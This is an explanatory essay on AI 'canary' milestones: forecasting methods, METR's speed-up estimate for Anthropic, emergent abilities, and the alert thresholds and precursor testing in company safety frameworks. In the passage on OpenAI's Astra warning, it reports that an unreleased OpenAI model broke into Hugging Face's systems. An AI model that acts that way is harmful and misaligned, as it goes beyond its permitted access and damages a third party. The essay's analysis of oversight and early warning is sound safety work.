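By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of this approach "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They didn't know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They disagreed about whether doubling times would keep getting shorter. So they added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

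Some forecasters extrapolate uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI. They subtract one first, because an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help at all. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings bring it to 2, which makes the engineers three times as fast. Uplift reflects real work more closely than a benchmark score does, but estimates of it have often been wrong.

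#### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts far more than any benchmark had. If progress was about twice as fast as before and AI caused about 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

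Using several methods, they now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
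| Extend the uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on what staff at AI companies report about their own productivity.

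The full model gives the earliest date and may be the least reliable of the five. It simulates many possible futures and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. By Kokotajlo's own August figures, that discards more than 96% of them, so the forecast comes from futures that had been very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss why the model was wrong, but reach no firm conclusion. The predicted date was later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold.

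The starting figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that when METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the faster pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. At 1.1, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 8%, and a forecast based on it would have been much later.

### Expert panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of people for forecasts instead of building a model. For its 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) questions that included some on AI benchmarks, such as MATH and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts on benchmarks such as FrontierMath and on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Benchmark questions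 have clear answers within a few years, so the institute can check who was right. The same people also forecast distant events, and nobody can check those forecasts yet.

On the platform Metaculus, anyone can forecast, and a question resolves when an event meets criteria that its writer set in advance. For the question on "weakly general AI", a single system has to meet four:

- pass a Turing test of the kind required for the silver Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots
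- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni used as a canary
- score at least as high as 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general AI system" is stricter. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges trying to expose it. It must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. It has to average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%. Finally, it has to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt.

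Clear criteria make such a question possible to resolve, but they also make it differ from the event people care about. The question resolves only when the last criterion is met. If each of the four had an 80% chance of being met by 2030 and they were independent, the chance of all four would be only 41%. A system that transformed office work but couldn't direct a robot would not resolve the stricter question. The SAT criterion also excludes any model trained on more than a few old exams, however good it is at mathematics.

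### Which milestones would change a forecast?

Forecasters can use the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees to test whether a milestone is informative enough to count as a canary. They estimate the probability of a distant event, then re-estimate it assuming a near-term milestone happens and again assuming it doesn't. They can repeat this along each branch, estimating how a second milestone would change the forecast given the outcome of the first.

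Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2030. The table shows invented forecasts for three milestones that might happen by the end of 2027. The average change weights each of the two possible changes by its probability.

| Milestone | Chance it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept half of the agents' papers in new shadow evaluations | 20% | 70% | 20% | 16 points |
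| A model sets a new record in mathematics | 90% | 31% | 21% | 1.8 points |
| AI designs and trains its own successor without help | 2% | 95% | 28.7% | 2.6 points |

For the papers, the average change is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 points. A perfect indicator, which would move the forecast to either 0% or 100%, would have an average change of 42 points. The mathematics record would barely change the forecast because almost everyone expects it. AI designing its own successor would change the forecast dramatically, but is so unlikely by 2027 that watching for it probably won't change the forecast much. The papers are the best canary because their outcome is uncertain and either result would matter.

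The two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must also average to the current forecast of 30%, as they do here (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30). It would be inconsistent to say that success would raise the forecast to 70% but failure would leave it at 30%.

In its 2024 study *Conditional Trees*, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This suggests that popular questions make poor canaries. However, the informativeness scores measure how much forecasters think they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they should change them.

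Conditional trees test how informative a canary is, but not whether it would help cause the later event, which is the link Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows were meant to represent. Passing expert review, for example, might score highly but just be a symptom of better judgement. A symptom can still be a good warning sign if it appears early enough.

#### What AI researchers would look for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, provides many milestones to test this way. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two of them discussed milestones.

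Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One professor would be convinced by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Several people mentioned METR's time horizons, and one chose 40 hours as an important threshold, perhaps five doublings away. That threshold turned out to be hard to observe because METR's task suite can't reliably measure horizons that long.

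Five researchers wanted a demonstration, even an unreliable one. One of them would accept AI training a seven-billion-parameter model almost entirely on its own. Three mentioned a large increase in researchers' productivity, and one of these specified a tenfold increase. Others would look for signs that companies were keeping their best models to themselves, or that models were becoming equally good at everything instead of excellent at mathematics and poor at creative writing.

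Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the difficulty was recognising a good idea among many bad ones. A researcher at a large technology company would therefore watch for a model that gets better at judging research ideas in fields it wasn't trained on. Models were still weak at this kind of judgement in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues.

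The interviewees were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some joined because they had written about self-improving AI. Most interviewees did not give probabilities for their milestones, so the study shows what researchers find persuasive but can't be used to rank the milestones by how informative they are.

### Forecasts in late 2026

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues agreed that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the shift towards earlier dates was right but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a realistic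 possibility.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The article adds that most people in the AI safety community still expect the worst risks in a few years rather than a few months, and that sceptics objected to drawing such conclusions from a report with most of its evidence removed.

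Broader groups gave later dates, though they did so before METR's report came out. The table includes the June 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Metaculus's dates from July. The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave its median date on the assumption that they do. The last two rows come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

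| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, better than most top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
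| Grace and colleagues' survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and AI experts gave about 25%. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

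People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits predictions that a METR employee made on 14 January for all of 2026. A month later, the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative. The author at Redwood Research had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, not 20 times.

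*AI 2027* has a better record on near-term benchmarks. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that its predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, though these were the easiest to check. According to Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project later estimated that overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, but that uplift, the help AI gives researchers, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%.

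METR's November estimate then put the AI-driven speed-up ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal may be real, but the 17% and METR's figure measure different things, and both are rough estimates. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The link between scores and effects has been at least as hard to predict as the scores. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would double the pace of companies' research once horizons reached about six months of work, which it expected in early 2028. METR thinks Anthropic had nearly reached that pace by October 2026. If so, either the horizons of Anthropic's internal models were far longer than anyone had measured, or a much shorter horizon was enough.

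These cases don't show that every forecast is too cautious, because people are more likely to write about a surprising mistake than an ordinary success. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records also suggests that extrapolated horizons are too optimistic about real work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its methods are.

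### Why do forecasts differ by decades?

Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which is a similar question. Full automation also requires somebody to buy and install the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

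Small differences in the target can also become large differences in the date if progress slows down. Progress might slow after 2030 because AI companies have been buying computing power at a rate that would cost trillions of dollars to sustain. Suppose that horizons double every four months until the end of 2029 and every three years after that. Two people who agree on this trend would predict 2029 if they thought transformative AI needed ten more doublings from 16 hours, but about 2045 if they thought it needed 16 doublings.

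How well test results predict performance in real work is harder to settle. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised when models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. The early dates are plausible if judgement improves along with coding, but if it needs a new training method, coding trends can't be used to predict when that improvement will come. Witkin makes a similar objection to using METR's software tasks to predict the replacement of office workers in general.

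Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Staff at the companies have seen progress that outsiders haven't, and remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and some fear colleagues would see them as cranks if they discussed an intelligence explosion.

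More benchmark scores of the same kind won't resolve these disagreements if both sides expect the scores to rise. Forecasters would learn more from testing a question on which their predictions differ, such as whether agents' work on open research questions can pass expert review by the end of 2027.

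## Can a canary give warning in time?

A canary gives a useful warning only if later capabilities depend on it, people can see progress on it, and they have time to act before the later capabilities arrive. Birds in coal mines met all three conditions because the gas that made them collapse would soon have harmed the miners, the collapse was easy to see, and the miners could usually get out. Canary capabilities in AI have met these conditions only partly.

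### What became of the canaries of 2020 and 2021?

The table shows how far Etzioni's four canaries and Cremer and Whittlestone's three had come by late 2026.

| Canary | Source | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Turing tests | Etzioni | Reached, with pronoun puzzles around 2019 and long conversations from 2022 |
| Self-driving cars | Etzioni | Driverless taxis since 2020, but only in selected areas |
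| AI doctors | Etzioni | Good at interviewing patients by text in trials, but not at a doctor's whole job |
| Formulating learning problems | Etzioni | Weak |
| Symbol-like representations | Cremer and Whittlestone | Partly present in models studied from 2023 |
| Positing unobservables | Cremer and Whittlestone | Good at the hidden rules of small games, unproven elsewhere |
| Flexible memory | Cremer and Whittlestone | Strong within a session, limited between sessions |

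A model had nearly matched people on the original pronoun puzzles before Etzioni published his list in February 2020. Three months earlier, Sakaguchi and colleagues at his institute reported in *WinoGrande* that a model trained on a large new set of such puzzles solved 90% of the original ones, compared with 92% for people. It solved only 79% of the new ones, compared with 94% for people, so the original set overstated its ability. The other half of this canary was holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic, which ChatGPT could do by the end of 2022.

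Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix within eight months of the article. In 2024, Tu and colleagues at Google reported in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* that their system AMIE diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did. But both AMIE and the doctors had to use text chat, which doctors rarely use for diagnosis.

AI has made the least progress on the canary that Etzioni explained most fully, formulating its own learning problems. Etzioni's LessWrong critic agreed in 2020 that this was a real canary and guessed that it would take more than ten years. That guess looks reasonable so far. People gave the agents in the shadow evaluations their research questions, and the agents still dropped the ambitious parts within a day.

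#### Was the graph wrong about memory?

AI models have advanced much further in mathematics than in continual learning. They went from solving half of the MATH competition problems in 2022 to nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026, but by October of that year even the best models had improved only modestly at a board game with practice.

This gap is consistent with the graph. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that mathematical reasoning depended on symbol-like representations, and none of the five arrows they drew from flexible memory leads to mathematical reasoning. Good progress on representations and little on memory would produce similar results.

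Analogical reasoning is a harder case, because in the graph it does depend on flexible memory. GPT-6.2 solved almost all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require analogical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues had scored its predecessor, GPT-5, at zero on long-term memory storage, and no test since has shown long-term memory improving nearly as much as puzzle solving. One possible explanation is that the graph was wrong and analogical reasoning never needed flexible memory.

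The other reading is that models got enough flexible memory from their context windows. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and some models could process a million by 2026. Models also became good at in-context learning, which means learning a task from the prompt without changing their weights. A puzzle with three examples fits easily into a context window, so a model can compare the examples and reuse what it finds within one session.

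The evidence favours the second reading. Abilities that fit into one session have improved much faster than those that must last from one session to the next, as we would expect if models were using the context window in place of memory. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also support this reading. Better memory led to better learning in that case, and the model's score rose sharply when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning.

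But this defence could explain away almost any result that contradicts the graph. Whenever an ability arrives early, a defender can say that the system must have had enough memory. This is easy to claim because the definition of flexible memory doesn't specify how long a system must keep what it stores. To test the arrow, researchers would have to state in advance how much memory an ability needs, then vary the memory and see whether the ability appears. Cremer and Whittlestone said that only trying the method and tracking its predictions could show how accurate it is.

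Even if the arrow is right, someone who watched only for lasting memory would have missed the speedup that METR describes in 2026. METR thinks that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although those models still learn little from one session to the next. But Cremer and Whittlestone chose their canaries to warn of HLMI, and AI that assists human researchers can speed up research without being close to HLMI.

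### Can people see it coming?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appear like this, a canary may show no progress until it is too late.

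Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden gains in ability to the scoring. If a test gives credit only for exact answers, a sum with one wrong digit gets the same zero as a random guess. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough metric.

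For example, if an answer has 20 steps that must all be right and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 100 steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 82% |

A system that gets 80% of the steps right has learned a lot, but it would more likely than not score zero on a test of 50 such questions. Improving from 95% to 99% per step then raises the share of correct answers by 46 percentage points. Someone who tracked only complete answers would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, while someone who tracked the steps would see steady progress.

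The leap is still real. An attacker needs every step to work to break into a network, so the danger to the victim does rise suddenly. Canaries should therefore measure the steps as well as the result. That requires identifying the steps, which is harder for a task like designing a good experiment than for adding numbers.

Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On several benchmarks, models scored no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with metrics that gave partial credit.

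Some jumps may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task they were still failing. The ability appeared earlier, and in the best cases the results predicted how models with up to four times as much training compute would perform without the extra training. The compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year in 2024, so a fourfold lead would have given roughly a year's warning. The method depends on progress coming from larger training runs, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead.

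The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and July 2026 probably came partly from the scoring formula, which lowers the scores of slow successes. A gentler formula would have shown more of the early progress. But models mostly either failed a game or played it about as efficiently as people, so some of the jump was real.

#### Progress that outsiders learn about late

Progress inside a company can also be invisible to outsiders, and the company itself may notice it late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article partly credited to a bot, compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration of its research until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

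The warning is delayed because benchmarks measure finished models, and the research behind those models happened months earlier. Researchers also need scores from several models to confirm a faster trend, and by then the company may already be using their successors.

### How much warning time is there?

Cremer and Whittlestone's method assumes a delay between a canary and the capabilities that follow. They accept that the delay may sometimes be very short, and suggest that later graphs include estimates of how long each step will take.

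Etzioni was more confident, writing that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic found this inconsistent, because an AI that can do a doctor's whole job or frame its own learning problems would already be close to human-level AI. The critic compared Etzioni's position to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic begins, since a local outbreak is a good warning of a pandemic but comes too late to start training epidemiologists.

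#### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several AI companies have tried to give themselves the time they need through safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. In a framework, the company identifies a capability that would be too dangerous without further protection, such as the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help. It commits to having stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches that level, or to stopping.

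A test that detects only the dangerous capability gives no time to prepare. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework therefore uses early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, a score set below the dangerous level. The gap between the two has to be large enough that a model just under the alert threshold won't reach the dangerous level before the next tests.

Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous. If horizons double every four months and the company tests every six, horizons grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The alert threshold must then be no higher than 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours. If the company also needs three months to install its safeguards, it must allow for nine months of growth.

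| Time to allow for | Growth if horizons double every four months | Alert threshold | Growth if they double every three months | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 2 times | 20 hours |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 4 times | 10 hours |
| Nine months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours | 8 times | 5 hours |

These margins are probably too small because they are based on smooth growth and accurate measurements of the horizon. A single new model can bring many months' worth of progress at once, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. A cautious company would therefore compare the top of the range with the threshold, in which case Opus 4.6 would have set off every alert in the table.

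Most frameworks are too vague for such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

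Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, set its threshold for self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Seven companies scored 10% or less for stating how often they would test. Anthropic got full marks by specifying both a time period and an increase in computing power, and Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold.

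Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments written in the frameworks, so a company that tests often without promising to would score badly. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Still, an outsider can't calculate whether a margin is large enough without knowing the threshold and the interval between tests.

#### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and continued testing. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level.

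OpenAI gained a few weeks by acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for a final result. But real harm came before OpenAI had announced that any model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also lists a security incident from the same weeks, in which a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

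### Do precursors always come first?

A developer can get earlier warnings by looking for the parts of a dangerous capability before the whole appears. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls these parts precursory capabilities and defines them as skills that the dangerous action requires. For example, to take over a company's network, an AI system might have to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and move from one computer to the next unnoticed. The developer could test for each skill separately and tighten its safeguards as more of them appear.

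Testing for the precursors of a dangerous capability applies the canary idea to one danger at a time. Pistillo wants a standard list of precursors for each dangerous capability, so that companies test for the same things and outsiders can check their claims. Companies could agree on a first version through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and standards organisations such as ISO could refine it.

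Pistillo discusses the objection that such a list can't be accurate or complete because capabilities appear too quickly and experts understand them too poorly. Speed is a serious problem because an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and if time horizons doubled every four months, they would become 512 times as long in that period. He replies that companies can start with the precursors experts already agree on and update the list as they learn more. That seems right, though the precursors everyone agrees on may also give the least warning.

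Pistillo defines a precursor as a skill without which the dangerous action is impossible, so it must come before the action. But it is unclear whether anyone can tell which skills are necessary. Experts may base their list on how people do the task, but an AI system may do it differently. For instance, an agent without lasting memory can keep notes in files, so someone waiting for lasting memory to appear would raise the alarm too late.

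A precursor can also come first and give no warning. Nearly every current model can write code, so that ability does little to predict whether a model will soon be able to attack a network. One training run may also improve all the necessary skills at once. If the previous model had none of them and the new one has them all, the precursors and the danger arrive together. Children and animals, whose development Cremer and Whittlestone took as a guide, acquire abilities gradually and in view of others, whereas a company may test its models only a few times a year.

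### False alarms and missed warnings

Cremer and Whittlestone, who prefer false alarms to missed warnings, accept that a wrong canary could waste money and distract from more important problems. But they think that without a shared map, each expert would rely on private guesses, which would probably be wrong more often.

How cautious to be depends on what the response costs. Suppose that a response costs F and prevents a harm that would cost M. If the probability of danger is p, responding is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the expected waste:

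p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as the disruption from the response, it makes sense to respond at any probability of harm above about 2%. If the response is ten times as disruptive, such as a long pause in training instead of tighter security, the probability has to be above 17%. A low threshold therefore suits only the less disruptive responses, because the others need stronger evidence.

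Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. If a company tests for 20 capabilities and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, each round of testing has an 88% chance of producing at least one. People will soon ignore the alarms if they have to cancel their plans each time, but they may not mind if they only have to run another test.

Some critics distrust this kind of reasoning. Etzioni compared it to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, and thought such reasoning could justify almost anything. His critic replied that people wear seat belts even though a car crash today is far less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. Sarma and colleagues at RAND take a middle position. They think being unprepared would do severe harm, but warn that the harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions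 that never happened. Strict rules may also favour large companies over new ones and hold back AI tools that defend against attacks.

### Should a threshold trigger a response automatically?

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues argued against treating AI milestones as tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI systems had already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone had changed policy much. They expected future milestones to have as little effect, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute a threshold's importance when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

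They recommend following five groups of indicators instead:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- the share of AI research that AI does, and whether it contributes new ideas
- productivity and the depth of adoption in the economy
- the cost of training runs, and whether spending more still brings better models
- capabilities that affect national security, such as hacking and the design of biological weapons

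Each group is meant to inform a particular disagreement. The research automation group, for example, bears on whether AI will speed up its own development, and the productivity group on how quickly new capabilities will change the economy.

The indicators also become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues named ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as reasoning tests on which models were still well below experts. AI had nearly reached the maximum score on FrontierMath's hardest tier by September and on ARC-AGI-2 by November. A government that adopted the list in spring would have needed new tests by autumn.

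Sarma and colleagues argue against tripwires but still want clear triggers for reassessment. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. These positions are compatible because a trigger can require a government to hold a review without deciding its outcome.

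#### The case for committing in advance

A company that reaches a threshold has a strong incentive to dismiss it. The company has just built its best model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. If it has already published how it will respond, others can at least see when it changes its mind. Stelling and colleagues make a similar argument for stating in advance how much risk is acceptable.

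Recent changes show how weak these commitments can be. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework with a much more flexible one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new version as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. Old thresholds may well need updating, and OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is improving its framework or avoiding its commitments.

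Anthropic's threshold for research automation can be met in two ways. A model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or the company's models could make two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that AI was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seemed likely to continue. METR calculated from the August risk report's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought that Anthropic might already have met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "no". These researchers had seen far more information than the public and still couldn't settle whether a threshold with a number in it had been met, which supports RAND's view that such thresholds don't work well as automatic triggers.

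Anthropic's policy lets the company act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that this avoids waiting for measurements that arrive late. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public report.

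Meeting the threshold didn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

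The case against automatic responses is strongest for broad milestones, such as a doubling in the pace of research, where people disagree about how to measure them and what to do about them. It is weaker for narrow dangers. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer knows roughly what to do first, which is to protect the model from theft and restrict what it can access. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, even before a model goes on sale. A sensible rule might make those first steps automatic and leave later steps to a review with a fixed deadline.

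### Does measuring a canary speed it up?

Cremer and Whittlestone worried that their method could bring transformative AI closer. Researchers can use a map of the milestones to see which problems matter most, and a good benchmark to measure their progress. ARC Prize and DeepMind have offered prize money to draw attention to abilities that AI lacks. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar effect in the computer industry, where Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

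Cremer and Whittlestone replied that the method needs caution but is still worth using. They expected the benefits of giving society time to discuss and influence AI to outweigh the risk, especially for people with little say in its development. They wanted citizens as well as experts to join those discussions, and suggested that early warnings could show which technologies deserved public attention and money first.

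By 2026, naming memory or continual learning as a canary probably revealed little to AI companies, which were already working on both. A detailed test is more useful to developers than a name, because they can train against it. Test-makers can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks private and publishing only the scores. But the more they keep private, the less the public can check, and Cremer and Whittlestone's reply depends on the public being well informed.
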